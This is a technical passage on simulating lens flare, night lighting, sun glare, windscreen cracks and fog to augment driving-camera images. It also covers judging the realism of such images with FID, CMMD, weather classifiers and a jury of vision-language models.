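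Even slight scattering matters at night. In *ISETHDR*, a simulation of night driving scenes, Liu, Shah and Wandell (2024) report that lamps can be 100,000 times as bright as dark areas nearby. Suppose a headlight this bright covers 100 pixels, beside a pedestrian in a dark coat. If the glass scatters one thousandth of the headlight's light evenly over the surrounding 10,000 pixels, each pixel showing the coat receives as much light from the flare as from the coat itself. By day the coat would be thousands of times brighter, and the flare would not be noticeable.

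### Reflective flare

Light can also bounce between the glass surfaces inside the lens and reach the sensor in the wrong place, where it forms discs, rings or polygons known as ghosts. An uncoated surface reflects about 4% of the light, and an anti-reflective coating lowers this to less than 1%. A ghost needs at least two reflections, so it contains about 0.16% of the lamp's light without coatings and less than 0.01% with them. A lens with five separate elements has ten surfaces, so 10 × 9/2 = 45 pairs of surfaces can each produce a ghost. Many ghosts look blue, purple or pink because the coatings work better for some wavelengths than for others.

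Ghosts typically lie on the line through the lamp and the centre of the image, and they move in the opposite direction to the lamp. If oncoming headlights drift left in the image, their ghosts drift right, perhaps across the road surface. An augmentation for video has to reproduce this movement.

A program that has the shape, spacing and glass type of every lens element can trace rays through each pair of reflections and compute where the ghosts fall. Such data are often unavailable for commercial cameras, so Wu, He and colleagues photographed the ghosts instead. In a dark room, they turned a smartphone camera past a bright lamp in steps of 0.15°, from −75° to 75°, and interpolated between the resulting 1,000 images to get 2,000. The patterns carry over to lenses of similar design, but a flare-removal network trained on them did worse on ghosts from a fisheye lens, a type common in cars'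 surround-view cameras.

A carmaker that knows its lens design could simulate flare by ray tracing. In *SOLAS*, Jakab, Barthel and colleagues (2025) used this method for optical blur. They traced rays through a known two-element lens and applied the result to simulated images from automotive fisheye cameras. The average error relative to the industrial program Zemax was about 0.023. However, the lens had a field of view of only ±2°, and they modelled aberrations but not ghosts.

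Dai, Li and colleagues describe a simpler two-dimensional method that draws the ghosts as a row of aperture-shaped discs. When the lamp is far from the image centre, the program cuts off part of each disc, because the rim of a real lens would block some of the light.

### Adding flare before clipping and gamma

Flare adds light, so a simulation should add it before clipping and gamma encoding. An augmentation that starts from a stored photograph must first undo the gamma curve, then add the flare, clip the result and apply the curve again. With a gamma of 2.2, a flare that adds 5% of the clipping level to every pixel would have a stored value of 65 on its own.

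| Surface | Stored value before | Light before | Light with flare | Correct stored value | Sum of stored values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark coat | 40 | 0.017 | 0.067 | 75 | 105 |
| Wall behind it | 180 | 0.465 | 0.515 | 189 | 245 |
| White van | 220 | 0.723 | 0.773 | 227 | 285, clipped to 255 |

When the flare is added correctly, it brightens the coat much more than the wall, and the difference between them shrinks from 140 to 114. Adding stored values leaves the difference at 140 and turns the van pure white. This method therefore doesn't reproduce the loss of contrast in dark areas that makes a pedestrian hard to detect, and it removes detail in bright areas that a camera would have kept.

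Wu, He and colleagues add flare in linear light. Because the exact gamma of their source photographs is unknown, they draw it at random between 1.8 and 2.2. They also add noise *N*, so that the flare image *F* and the clean image *I*₀ give

$$I_F = I_0 + F + N$$

Undoing gamma does not recover clipped values. If a headlight in the photograph has the value 255, its true brightness is lost, and so is the correct strength of its flare. For this reason, Liu and colleagues object to pasting flare into ordinary photographs. They also point out that flare is a convolution, in which every point of a headlight produces its own shifted copy of the PSF. The formula still holds because a convolution is a sum, but *F* must match the lamp's size and brightness. A streak computed for a single point is too sharp for a headlight that fills hundreds of pixels.

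### Ready-made flare images

Many researchers add flare by overlaying images from an existing collection instead of simulating the optics. Most of these collections were made to train networks that remove flare from photographs, but the same images can add flare to a driving dataset. The removal networks could also process camera images before they reach a detector. *Flare7K* (2022) contains 5,000 scattering and 2,000 reflective flares for night scenes, modelled on night photographs and made with Optical Flares, a plug-in for film effects. It separates each scattering flare into lamp, streak and glare, so an engineer can strengthen the streak without changing the rest.

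The extended version, *Flare7K++*, adds 962 photographs of real flare from three smartphones. Between shots, the photographers wiped the lenses with a finger, a silk scarf or a nylon cloth to vary the smears. The real images were needed because networks trained only on the artificial flares left artefacts around the lamps.

Dai, Li and colleagues criticise the older collection by Wu and He's group because its photographed flares look much alike, all coming from one camera and one lamp at a fixed distance. They count 2,001 photographed and 3,000 simulated flares in it, while its makers describe 2,000 of each. They also consider the flares in their own collection, *Flare7K*, closer to real night images. If they are right, carefully imitating the look of flares gave more realistic results than simulating wave optics with randomly chosen dirt. However, *Flare7K* is hardly physics-based, since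 none of its settings corresponds to a scratch width or a lens coating.

The collection is still widely used. For example, the training images for *SLCFormer* (2025), a flare-removal network, come from it. Its real images were taken with phones, so a car camera behind a wiped windscreen may show different flare patterns.

Placement also matters. Dai, Li and colleagues note that any ghost can be paired with any streak because the two arise independently. The ghost still has to lie opposite the lamp, however. *Toward Real Flare Removal* (2023) found that adding ghosts without regard to this symmetry improved flare removal only a little, and that respecting it helped further. The pasted lamp also needs a plausible location, because a headlight in front of a house could teach a detector that flare and vehicles are unrelated.

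### A night scene through a simulated camera

Liu and colleagues avoid the problem of clipped lamps by rendering the street from scratch. Their dataset contains 2,000 country roads with vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and deer. The program renders each scene four times: lit only by the sky, only by headlights, only by street lamps, and only by other lamps such as tail lights. Because light adds up, a weighted sum of the four gives any time of day without further ray tracing:

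$$L(x,y,\lambda) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,L_i(x,y,\lambda)$$

For a night scene, the engineer lowers the weight of the sky by several orders of magnitude and leaves the headlights at full strength. The program convolves the light at each wavelength with the point spread function (PSF) of a lens. The engineer can set the lens's aperture shape, dust and scratches. A sensor model then computes how many photons each pixel collects, adds noise and clips the result.

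The group compared the simulation with photos from a Google Pixel 4a at exposure times from 5 to 40 milliseconds. In both, a longer exposure makes a cyclist or motorcyclist easier to see at first, but then flare from the headlights behind hides part of the figure. The comparison is by eye and between two different streets, because nobody can measure the light from every point of a moving night scene. The lens model omits ghosts, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge can be clearly visible at night.

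The simulation lets engineers compare sensors before building them into a car. One design gives each pixel a second detector that is 100 times less sensitive and keeps working where flare saturates the first. In a simulated scene with strong flare, this made a hidden motorcyclist visible. Over the whole dataset, however, the detection score for cars stayed at 0.39, and the score for people rose only from 0.224 to 0.244. These scores are averages over 2,000 scenes, so a few scenes with severe flare barely change them, even if those scenes are the dangerous ones.

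This pipeline cannot use photographs directly, but an engineer could find the lamps in a photograph with a segmentation model, assign them a plausible brightness and convolve only these areas with the PSF. This would at least give the flare a realistic strength relative to the street. Liu and colleagues report that headlights and street lamps often exceed 6,000 candelas per square metre, compared with 1 to 10 for large parts of a night scene.

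### Low sun and its shadows

The sun can cause the same flare as a headlight, but it also lights the street. Its height and its direction from the vehicle, the two measures in BSI's taxonomy, determine where the glare appears and how shadows fall. If the sun is 15° above the horizon, straight ahead of a level camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, it appears 1,000 × tan 15°, or 268 pixels, above the horizon in the image. A pedestrian 1.7 m tall then casts a shadow 1.7/tan 15°, or 6.3 m, long towards the camera.

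Pasting a flare into the sky of a photograph does not change the shadows already there. If those shadows point away from the camera, the sun was behind it, and the flare wrongly places the sun in front. Photographs taken under an overcast sky are a better starting point because they have no hard shadows to remove.

To add shadows, a program can use the depth map to place every road pixel in 3D and trace a line from it towards the sun. If the line hits an object, the pixel loses the direct sunlight but keeps the light from the sky. If the sky provides 20% of the light on the road, the shadow multiplies the light by 0.2, and a stored value of 150 falls to 72. Multiplying the stored value by 0.2 would give 30, which is far too dark. The sky's share of the light on a flat road increases as the sun gets lower, so shadows from a low sun are long but comparatively pale.

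Surfaces missing from the photograph cause errors in simulated shadows, as they do in reflections. The depth map does not show how long a van is, so the width of a shadow it casts sideways is uncertain, and buildings outside the frame cast no simulated shadow. Low sun from ahead is fairly favourable because many of the objects that cast shadows towards the car are in the picture.

When the sun is in the frame, the camera also shortens its exposure, which darkens everything else. In the coat-and-wall example, suppose the camera records only a quarter of the scene's light and the flare still adds 5% of the clipping level. The coat then has a stored value of 68 and the wall 113. The difference between them falls from 140 to 45, a much larger drop than the flare alone causes. An augmentation that adds glare without changing the exposure therefore produces images that are too easy for the detector.

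The glare model of Mots'oehli, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Refractive Distortions and Weather-Induced Artifacts for Resource-Constrained Autonomous Perception*, leaves out all of this in exchange for speed. It adds a soft round glow to dashcam images from South Africa:

$$I_{\text{flare}} = \mathrm{clip}\left(I + 255\,\beta\,e^{-d^2/2r^2},\;0,\;255\right)$$

Here *d* is the distance in pixels from the centre of the glow, which lies at a random point in the upper part of the image. The radius *r* is about 30% of the image diagonal, and β is about 0.6. At the centre, the glow adds 153 to every stored value, so everything above 102 becomes white. The method works on stored values, adds no streaks or ghosts, and does not change the exposure or the shadows. It is a simple sun-shaped corruption that could serve as a baseline for a more physical glare model.

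### Why a darkened day photograph is not a night photograph

Dimming a daytime image lowers all brightness by the same factor, but at night the distribution of light also changes. A street lamp 8 m high that shines equally in all directions gives a point on the road 16 m from its base only 9% of the light that falls directly below it. Headlights illuminate a pedestrian 20 m away four times as strongly as one 40 m away. Shadows at night fall away from each lamp, while in a dimmed daytime image they still fall away from the sun. The dimmed image also lacks lit lamps and the flare they cause, which interferes with detection.

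Dimming a daytime image to simulate night also leaves too little noise relative to the signal. Suppose a pixel collects 10,000 electrons by day. Because photons arrive at random, the count fluctuates by its square root, 100 electrons or 1%. Dividing the image by 100 gives a value of 100 with a noise of 1, still 1%. A sensor that really collects only 100 electrons has a shot noise of 10 electrons. With 3 electrons of read noise from the electronics, the total is √(100 + 9) ≈ 10.4 electrons, or 10.4% of the signal, roughly ten times the relative noise in the dimmed image.

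Punnappurath, Abuolaim and colleagues (2022), in *Day-to-Night Image Synthesis for Training Nighttime Neural ISPs*, start from raw sensor data, before any gamma curve. They remove the colour of daylight, dim the image and tint it with usually five to seven night lamps, whose colours they measured with a grey card. Then they add noise whose variance depends on the brightness *I* of the pixel:

$$\tilde{I} = I + \mathcal{N}(0,\;\beta_1 I + \beta_2)$$

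The term β₁*I* describes the shot noise and β₂ the read noise. The values of β₁ and β₂ come from pairs of noisy and clean night pictures taken with the same phone, so another sensor needs its own values. In the example above, measured in electrons, β₁ would be 1 and β₂ would be 9, which gives a total variance of 109. The dimmed picture already has a variance of 1, so the program would have to add the remaining 108. Many simpler augmentations add equally strong noise everywhere, which is too much in dark areas or too little in bright ones.

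Each sensor pixel measures only red, green or blue, and the camera software fills in the other two colours from neighbouring pixels. This turns fine grain into small coloured blotches, so the simulation also has to add the noise before this step. Carlson and colleagues imitate the effect by sampling the noise on the pattern of the sensor's colour filters.

Punnappurath and colleagues place simulated lamps at random, without detecting real lamps in the picture. Their formula averages the lamps' effects with weights that add up to one at every pixel, so the lamps change the tint from place to place but produce hardly any bright pools or dark gaps. This suits their purpose of training software to turn a phone's raw data into pictures, which requires realistic colours and noise, but a pedestrian detector also has to detect a person only half lit by a street lamp.

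### Switching on the lamps in 3D

To simulate how lamps light a street, a program needs the street's shape, the properties of its surfaces and the position of every lamp. *Sun Off, Lights On* (Tzevelekakis, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) estimates all three from a single daytime photograph. One neural network estimates the distance to the surface at each pixel, and another estimates the direction each surface faces. The method then cleans up the depth along the outlines of objects and connects the pixels into a 3D mesh. Finally, it removes surfaces that falsely connect foreground objects to the background, because they would block light and cast false shadows.

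Another network finds the lamps, including those that are off by day. To train it, the group defined 16 categories, such as street lamps and vehicle headlights, and labelled 350 photographs by hand. The program switches lamps on at random, but in groups, so that both headlights of a car can share the same state and colour. The colours come from 60 photographs of a grey card under real night lamps. The group set the brightness range by experience rather than from measurements.

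Ray tracing then computes the light that each surface sends to the camera. For a perfectly matt surface, the calculation is

$$L_o = L_e + \frac{a}{\pi}\int L_i \cos\theta\;d\omega$$

*L*ₑ is the light the surface emits, which is zero unless the surface is a lamp. *L*ᵢ is the light arriving from a given direction at an angle θ to the surface normal, and the integral sums over all directions in front of the surface. The albedo *a* is the share of light the surface reflects. The program also adds the car's own headlights. Finally, it sets the exposure, applies gamma, adds a glow around the lamps and adds noise.

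The material estimates are the weakest part. A network estimates albedo by separating a surface's colour from the light falling on it, but the available network was trained on indoor scenes. If it mistakes a daytime shadow for dark asphalt, the shadow stays on the road in the simulated night image. Its estimates of surface roughness were so poor that Tzevelekakis and colleagues left out glossy reflection in all their experiments, so car paint has no highlights and wet asphalt has no streaks of light. Road signs and number plates, which reflect headlight beams straight back towards the car, do not light up as they should.

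The method also adds no motion blur, which increases in the dark because cameras need longer exposures. If a car crosses 20 m ahead of a camera at 50 km/h, and the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the car blurs across less than one pixel in a 1-millisecond exposure but about 28 pixels in a 40-millisecond exposure.

*NPSim* (2025), a thesis, converts day images to night images in a very similar way. It reports that only 345 night images in BDD100K are usable for segmentation, which explains the effort to simulate more.

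As in very dense simulated fog, the inherited labels may mark pedestrians who are completely hidden in the simulated night. Tzevelekakis and colleagues suspect that this is why training on images from a much simpler method, which only transfers the overall look of night photographs, led to slightly higher scores in their test on real night images.

### Cheap lenses and cracked glass

Glass in front of the sensor can also displace parts of the image. Mots'oehli and colleagues simulate the distortion of cheap dashcam lenses with a standard model in which the shift grows with the distance *r* from the image centre. In its simplest form, a point at *x* moves to

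$$x_d = x\,(1 + k_1 r^2)$$

With k₁ = −0.2 and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a point 500 pixels from the centre moves 25 pixels inwards. Further terms describe a tilted or badly centred lens. The pipeline also offers three random warps that simulate heat haze, uneven lens material and swirling air. The engineer sets the strength of the heat haze and the swirls in pixels, so it has no direct link to air temperature or wind.

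Unlike flare and noise, warping an image moves the objects in it, so the labels have to move too. The pipeline saves the displacement of every pixel, which can be used to adjust the labels. Mots'oehli and colleagues tested only how well neural networks restore the original image, so the effect on a detector is still unknown.

The paper's fog model is equally simple. Instead of using a depth map, it assumes that distance grows evenly from 0 m at the bottom of the picture to 160 m at the top, which puts the crown of a nearby tree almost 160 m away. The intended visibility is 100 m, which requires an extinction coefficient of 0.030 per metre. The paper prints 0.0375, which would mean a visibility of 80 m.

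Cracks in a windscreen or camera cover are harder to simulate. In *Fractured Glass, Failing Cameras*, Prabhakar, Girnar and Kusari (2026) first placed a camera behind a coin-sized crack in a real windscreen. The detector missed some vehicles and reported others that did not exist. In one case, its confidence in a correctly detected car rose from 0.75 to 0.92, perhaps because the crack emphasised an edge.

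The crack simulation scatters 10,000 points over a plane and connects them into triangles. An impact at a random point sends stress along the edges of the triangles, and edges more closely aligned with the direction of the impact carry more stress. The crack follows the edges with the highest stress, and a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that links a set of points, joins the overstressed points into the final pattern. A rendering step sets each crack's brightness according to the angle of the light, then blurs the crack because a camera focused on the road does not show the glass sharply. The whole process takes about 1.6 seconds, compared with roughly 20 hours for an existing high-resolution simulation.

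The crack simulation uses less physics than von Bernuth and colleagues' simulation of drops on a windscreen. The impact has a force of 500 units and the stress stops spreading at 300, but these units do not correspond to a measured type of glass. The published rendering formulas describe only reflected light, although a crack also bends the light that passes through it.

To test the result, Prabhakar and colleagues laid simulated cracks and photographs of real ones over driving images. They scored only objects behind the cracks. These are the AP values in per cent, at an overlap threshold of one half:

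| Images and detector | Class | Without cracks | Real cracks | Simulated cracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, YOLOv8 | Pedestrian | 25.6 | 69.7 | 17.8 |
| KITTI, YOLOv8 | Car | 59.0 | 50.7 | 57.7 |
| BDD100K, PVTv2 | Pedestrian | 66.5 | 54.3 | 26.0 |
| BDD100K, PVTv2 | Car | 80.4 | 70.1 | 56.8 |

The simulated cracks hardly affect the scores for cars in KITTI, but in BDD100K they lower them far more than the real cracks do. For pedestrians in KITTI, real and simulated cracks even have opposite effects. Prabhakar and colleagues explain the rise from 25.6% to 69.7% by the extra edges that a crack creates, but a few edges seem unlikely to raise the score that much. Real and simulated cracks cover different parts of the image, so the scores may also come from different sets of pedestrians.

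The real crack images in this comparison come from only 65 pictures on a stock-image website, which the group expanded to 10,000 by shifting, flipping and cropping. Engineers can use the simulated cracks to search for failures, but the scores do not support using them to predict how much a given crack would impair a detector.

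## Checking that augmented images resemble real ones

Engineers have to check separately whether people find a simulated fog image convincing, whether a neural network responds to it as it does to real fog, and whether its labels are still correct. People may find an image convincing even though a network responds to it quite differently from real fog. An image may also pass both of these checks even though a labelled pedestrian is no longer visible.

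Most of the evidence on whether augmented images resemble real ones comes from neural networks, and few researchers ask people to judge. Assion and colleagues list visual appearance first among the arguments for using synthetic data in a safety case and call user studies "relatively straightforward", but they only show example images. Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues mention one user study in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026). Participants in that study rated Tremblay and colleagues' hybrid rain more realistic than rain from earlier methods.

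### Two distances between sets of images

The usual measures compare a whole set of augmented images with a set of real ones. A network first turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes its content, so that similar images get similar lists.

The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* introduced in 2017, uses 2,048 numbers from the second-to-last layer of Inception-v3. This network learned to sort about a million photographs into 1,000 classes. FID treats each set of embeddings as a normal distribution with a centre μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the numbers vary together:

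$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_A - \mu_R \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_A + \Sigma_R - 2(\Sigma_A \Sigma_R)^{1/2}\right)$$

*A* stands for the augmented images and *R* for the real ones. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term measures how far apart the two centres are, and the second measures how much the spreads differ. Lower values mean greater similarity.

FID needs many images because each covariance matrix it estimates has 2,048 × 2,048 entries, about 4 million. A set of 500 images can vary in at most 499 directions, so the estimate shows no variation in the other 1,549. FID therefore overstates the distance between two small samples of the same kind of photograph. Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) needed more than 20,000 images for a reliable value in *Rethinking FID*.

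They propose CMMD instead. It uses embeddings from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million images with captions, and compares them in pairs:

$$\mathrm{CMMD} = 1000\left(\mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(r,r')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,r)]\right), \qquad k(x,y) = e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$$

Here *a* and *a*′ are embeddings of two augmented images, *r* and *r*′ are embeddings of two real ones, 𝔼 is the average over all such pairs, and σ is 10. The function *k* is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. CMMD rises when images resemble others in their own set more than those in the other set. It can be computed without a covariance matrix and gives steady values for small sets.

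Jayasumana and colleagues also compared both measures with human judgement. Raters saw pairs of pictures, one from a complete image generator and one from a version stopped early. They preferred the complete generator's picture in 92.5% of 1,633 comparisons. The complete generator also had the better CMMD score (0.72 against 0.95), but the version stopped early had the better FID score (18.4 against 21.4). Lower scores are better on both measures.

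Inception-v3 and CLIP learned from pictures of all kinds, not from driving tasks in particular, a drawback that Assion and colleagues acknowledge. *M3-Score* (2026) raises the same objection to using CMMD on medical images.

### How close A-BDD comes to real weather

Assion and colleagues calculated both distances for all 35 sets of A-BDD, five of which simulate sun glare, and for 15 sets that they made from the same photographs with Albumentations. The table gives the distances to 500 real rain images from BDD100K:

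| Images compared with real rain | FID | CMMD |
|---|---|---|
| Real rain | 60.5 | 0.02 |
| Real overcast | 64.9 | 0.38 |
| Real clear weather | 73.6 | 0.64 |
| A-BDD wet street | 62.0–69.1 | uncertain |
| A-BDD puddles | 63.5–67.6 | 1.31–1.32 |
| A-BDD overcast effect only | 66.5–67.6 | 1.06–1.34 |
| A-BDD shadow and sun glare | 65.3–67.0 | 0.52–0.66 |
| A-BDD rain streaks | 76.7–87.0 | 2.31–2.90 |
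| Albumentations, closest set | 80.9 | 1.31 |

The best wet-street set has an FID of 62.0, compared with 73.6 for unaltered clear images, and 27 of the 35 sets are closer to real rain than any Albumentations set. But the sun-glare sets, which contain no simulated rain, also score 65 to 67, so the rain effects can't account for most of the improvement over 73.6. Part of it may come from the source photographs, some of which show overcast skies, and part from the larger number of images, which lowers FID.

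The sets with only the overcast effect are a fairer baseline because they use the same photographs. They score at least 66.5, so the best wet-street set, the fourth level, improves on them by 4.5 points. That level includes drops on the lens. The first three levels score 65.9 to 67.2, about the same as the overcast effect alone.

The CMMD scores contradict the encouraging FID result. By CMMD, the sun-glare sets are closest to real rain, and the images with rain streaks are much farther from it than clear photographs are. Recomputing other published scores from the CMMD table also shows that it mislabels the values for the rain-composition sets as those for wet streets, so the CMMD value for the best wet-street set is unknown.

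BDD100K's rain images may explain part of the contradiction. Assion and colleagues found that many of them are hard to distinguish from fair-weather images and show only small puddles. Strong simulated rain could therefore look realistic and still differ greatly from them.

ACDC has more pronounced weather, and the fog augmentation does bring images closer to its real fog. The CMMD to that fog is 4.8 to 4.9 for the overcast effect alone and 3.92 for the best dense-fog set. Albumentations reaches 4.05 with fog that ignores depth, so by this measure a simple haze accounts for most of the improvement. All these distances are large because the two datasets differ in more than weather. The average FID between A-BDD and real rain is 74 for BDD100K and 129 for ACDC.

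### Classifying the simulated weather

A more direct test is to run a weather classifier on the augmented images. Assion and colleagues retrained the last layer of VGG16, an older image classifier, on 4,310 web photographs of fog, rain, snow and sun. It classified 78.5% of a cleaned set of ACDC images correctly. They then ran it on 800 images from each augmented set. In 12 of A-BDD's 35 sets, it assigned more than 70% of the images to a single class.

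The fog results are the strongest. The classifier recognised 91% to more than 99% of the images in the three densest fog sets as fog, but at most 44% in any Albumentations set. This is a clear advantage for the depth-based fog, but it hardly shows up in the CMMD scores.

There is no such advantage for rain, where the best A-BDD set and the best Albumentations set both reach 52%. The classifier labels at least 96% of the images in the three strongest rain-composition sets as fog, and almost none as rain. These sets include simulated fog, but an engineer who uses them to test a model in rain may mostly be testing it in haze.

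The sun class is a poor indicator of glare. The best sun-glare set reaches 75%, but so does one of the Albumentations fog sets, probably because the class also includes ordinary clear days.

Some sets lie closer to real rain by CMMD and still get more fog labels. Assion and colleagues therefore define a contrastive score, which is high if a set *X* is close to one condition and far from the others:

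$$C(X,i) = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{D(X,R_j)}{D(X,R_i)} - (n-1)$$

*D* is either FID or CMMD, $R_i$ is the set of real images for condition *i*, and *n* is the number of conditions. Across the 35 sets, the CMMD version correlates strongly with the number of images the classifier assigns to a condition (0.96 for fog, 0.90 for rain and 0.80 for sun glare). The FID version's correlations are only 0.46, 0.02 and 0.64.

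The score does not solve the problem that prompted it, though, because it always ranks the conditions for any one set in the same order as the plain distance. The formula equals the sum of all *n* distances divided by $D(X,R_i)$, minus *n*, and that sum is fixed for a given set. The weakest rain composition has a CMMD of 4.03 to rain and 4.09 to fog, which gives contrastive scores of 0.16 and 0.10. Both measures place the set closer to rain, but the classifier labels 46% of the images fog and about 10% rain. The score can indicate which of two sets will get more fog labels, but not which label will be the most common within a set.

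### A jury of vision-language models

Ruck and colleagues, at the London company Advai, used vision-language models, which take images and text as input, in place of human raters. They added fog, rain, snow and night to 40 clear-day photographs from ACDC, using six methods. Four were generative editors from 2025, given prompts such as a request for heavy rain with wet roads. The other two were imgaug and Albumentations, software libraries that apply fixed operations, such as adding noise for rain and changing gamma for night.

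The jury consisted of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received the original and the edited image and accepted the edit only if the new condition looked realistic and the rest of the scene had stayed the same. This gave 480 verdicts per method. The table shows the percentage of acceptances. The rain values for Flux and the two libraries, and imgaug's value for snow, were derived from the published averages and rejection counts.

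| Method | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Image Edit Plus | 98 | 93 | 93 | 96 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92 | 87 | 86 | 96 | 90 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 92 | 82 | 86 | 84 | 86 |
| Flux Kontext | 74 | 66 | 93 | 18 | 63 |
| imgaug | 62 | 19 | 8 | 16 | 26 |
| Albumentations | 64 | 17 | 3 | 13 | 24 |
| Real ACDC images | 99 | 93 | 92 | 100 | 96 |

The jury accepted images from Qwen, the best editor, about 3.6 times as often as images from imgaug, the better of the two libraries. The libraries came close to the editors only in fog, which a loss of contrast imitates fairly well. Flux failed on night scenes because it made many of them almost black.

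Ruck and colleagues treat the scores of real images as a practical ceiling, which Qwen's edited images reach for rain and slightly exceed for snow. But the two tests differ, because the jury saw each real image on its own and judged only the weather, as there was no edit that could have changed the scene. Some real images may also show barely visible drizzle or light snow, whereas an editing model prompted for heavy rain makes the rain obvious. An edited image can therefore score higher than a real one without being more realistic.

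The ceiling also depends on the juror. Gemini was the best at telling real images from edited ones. It accepted 99% of the real images but only 44% of the edited ones, while Claude accepted 76% of the edited images and GPT-4o accepted 72%. With Gemini as the only juror, Qwen's score falls to 85%, well below that of real images, and both libraries get about 1%. The ranking of the four editors stays the same, and Gemini did not favour the editor from its own company.

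As a second check, Ruck and colleagues measured how far the embedding *x* of each edited image lies from those of real images of the same condition *k*:

$$d_{\mathrm{rel}} = d_k(x) - d_0(x), \qquad d_k(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma_k^{-1}(x-\mu_k)}$$

The distance $d_k$ accounts for the spread of the real images, so a deviation counts more in directions where they vary little. Subtracting $d_0$, the same distance to all bad-weather images together, largely cancels the effect of features that street scenes share.

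With CLIP embeddings, the averages were 46.5 for GPT-Image-1, 53.7 for Qwen, 57.8 for Gemini, 99.9 for Flux, 201.5 for imgaug and 299.6 for Albumentations. Real images left out of the fit scored between 0.2 and 3.2. As with FID, the covariance matrix is a weak point, because it was estimated from roughly 800 real images per condition and each embedding has 768 numbers. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the exact values.

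Some obvious failures also have low distances. Nearly black night images from Flux, which all three jurors rejected, scored 92 to 142, while night images with plausible street lamps, which all three accepted, scored 337 to 406. Some rejected rain images had only a blue tint and no visible rain, yet their distances were as low as those of real ones. Ruck and colleagues therefore trust the jury more when the two measures disagree, but they base this on their own inspection of selected images. In general image-editing tests, scores from such models have correlated with human ratings at about 0.72 to 0.94, but nobody has checked this jury's verdicts against human ratings.

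The study did not test physics-based augmentation. Neither imgaug nor Albumentations uses a depth map, so the factor of 3.6 does not apply to fog that thickens with distance or to correctly placed reflections. One juror rejected an Albumentations fog image because the foreground had faded almost as much as the distant buildings, an error that a depth map corrects. Depth-based fog would probably do better, but the same jury would have to judge it to show by how much.

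### When labels no longer fit

Labels copied from the original image may no longer fit the augmented one, even if it looks realistic. Assion and colleagues report that most of their augmentations do not significantly alter or hide objects, but they do not count the exceptions, which are most likely in the densest fog and the strongest rain compositions.

With physics-based fog, a program can estimate which labels may be wrong because the fog hides the object. For example, fog with an extinction coefficient of 0.02 per metre gives a visibility of 150 m. If camera noise hides brightness differences below 3 on the scale from 0 to 255, a pedestrian who differs from the background by 180 in clear air remains detectable in this fog up to ln(180/3)/0.02, or about 205 m. If the difference is only 20, as for a dark coat in front of a hedge, the limit is 95 m. A single cut-off distance would therefore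 remove the labels of some visible people and keep those of some hidden ones.

Whether to keep the label on a pedestrian hidden by fog depends on whether the image is used for training or testing. In training, the label rewards the detector for drawing a box where the image shows only fog, which may raise its fabrication ratio. In a test, the label adds a miss that no detector could avoid. Deleting it makes the score fairer to the detector, but the vehicle could still hit the person. Such cases should be counted separately, since they may call for a narrower ODD or another sensor.

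When augmentation adds a car's reflection to a wet road, the original segmentation label is still correct because those pixels still show road. A detector that draws a box around the reflection has made an error. But if the people who labelled the real test images treated reflections as cars, the augmented images would train models to ignore reflections that are labelled as cars in the test set.

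Generative editors cause a different problem because they can remove or add objects. In one fog image, Qwen deleted a black car and a white van that the fog should only have faded. The van's label then marks empty road. If an editor adds a car, detecting it counts as a false positive.

A second set of language models sorted the jury's reasons for rejection. Nearly all rejections of imgaug's images were only for looking unrealistic. Two thirds of the rejections for Qwen and about three quarters for GPT-Image-1 were only for changes to the scene. Because the jury rejected few of these two models' images, such rejections make up roughly 4% and 10% of all verdicts, respectively. That may be tolerable in training, but in a safety test with thousands of images, someone would have to find and remove the faulty ones.

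### Choosing between physics and generative editing

The best argument for generative editing is how realistic its images look. A good editor can wet the road, turn the light grey and switch on the lamps in one step, without a separate model for each effect. This matters most for night and snow, which change nearly every surface in the picture. The editors' high scores also weaken the older view that generated weather is too unrealistic to use, at least for single images. Only tests on real photographs can show whether such images also improve a detector.

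Physics-based augmentation still offers more control than prompt-based image editors. A prompt for "heavy rain" does not specify a rate in millimetres per hour, and Ruck and colleagues did not test how reliably the editors meet a specified target.

Assion and colleagues chose A-BDD's parameters by looking at sample images, so its levels from 1 to 5 give the order of severity but not the visibility or rain rate. If a model fails at fog level 3, an engineer therefore has no visibility figure to compare with the ODD.

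Errors are also easier to trace in physics-based augmentation. If a pedestrian has a bright rim in simulated fog, the engineer can look for the fault in the depth map and correct it for every image. When a prompt-based image editor deletes a van by mistake, there is no equation to inspect, and a new prompt may remove something else. An engineer needs physics-based fog to find the visibility at which a detector starts to miss pedestrians. An editor's more complete scenes may be worth the extra work of checking the labels in a broad search for failures at night.

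## Finding the conditions in which a model fails

To search for weak spots systematically, an engineer first lists the factors in the ODD, such as fog, rain, road surface and the height of the sun, and divides each into a few levels. BSI's rain classes can be used directly as levels, but the engineer has to choose the visibilities for fog, for example 1,000, 500, 300 and 150 m if the ODD ends at 150 m. Each combination of levels is one cell of a test grid. The engineer should also decide before testing what counts as a weak spot, for instance a vanishing ratio for pedestrians at least five percentage points higher than in clear daylight.

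### Starting with real images

If real images with weather tags exist, the engineer tests the model on them first. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC without further training. The table shows how much of its clear-weather mAP each detector lost, in per cent:

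| Detector | mAP in clear weather | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.60 | 0 | 29 | 24 | 58 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.67 | 0 | 25 | 23 | 53 |
| YOLO11m | 0.68 | 0 | 24 | 24 | 54 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 0 | 19 | 16 | 50 |
| DETR | 0.28 | 3 | 35 | 24 | 63 |

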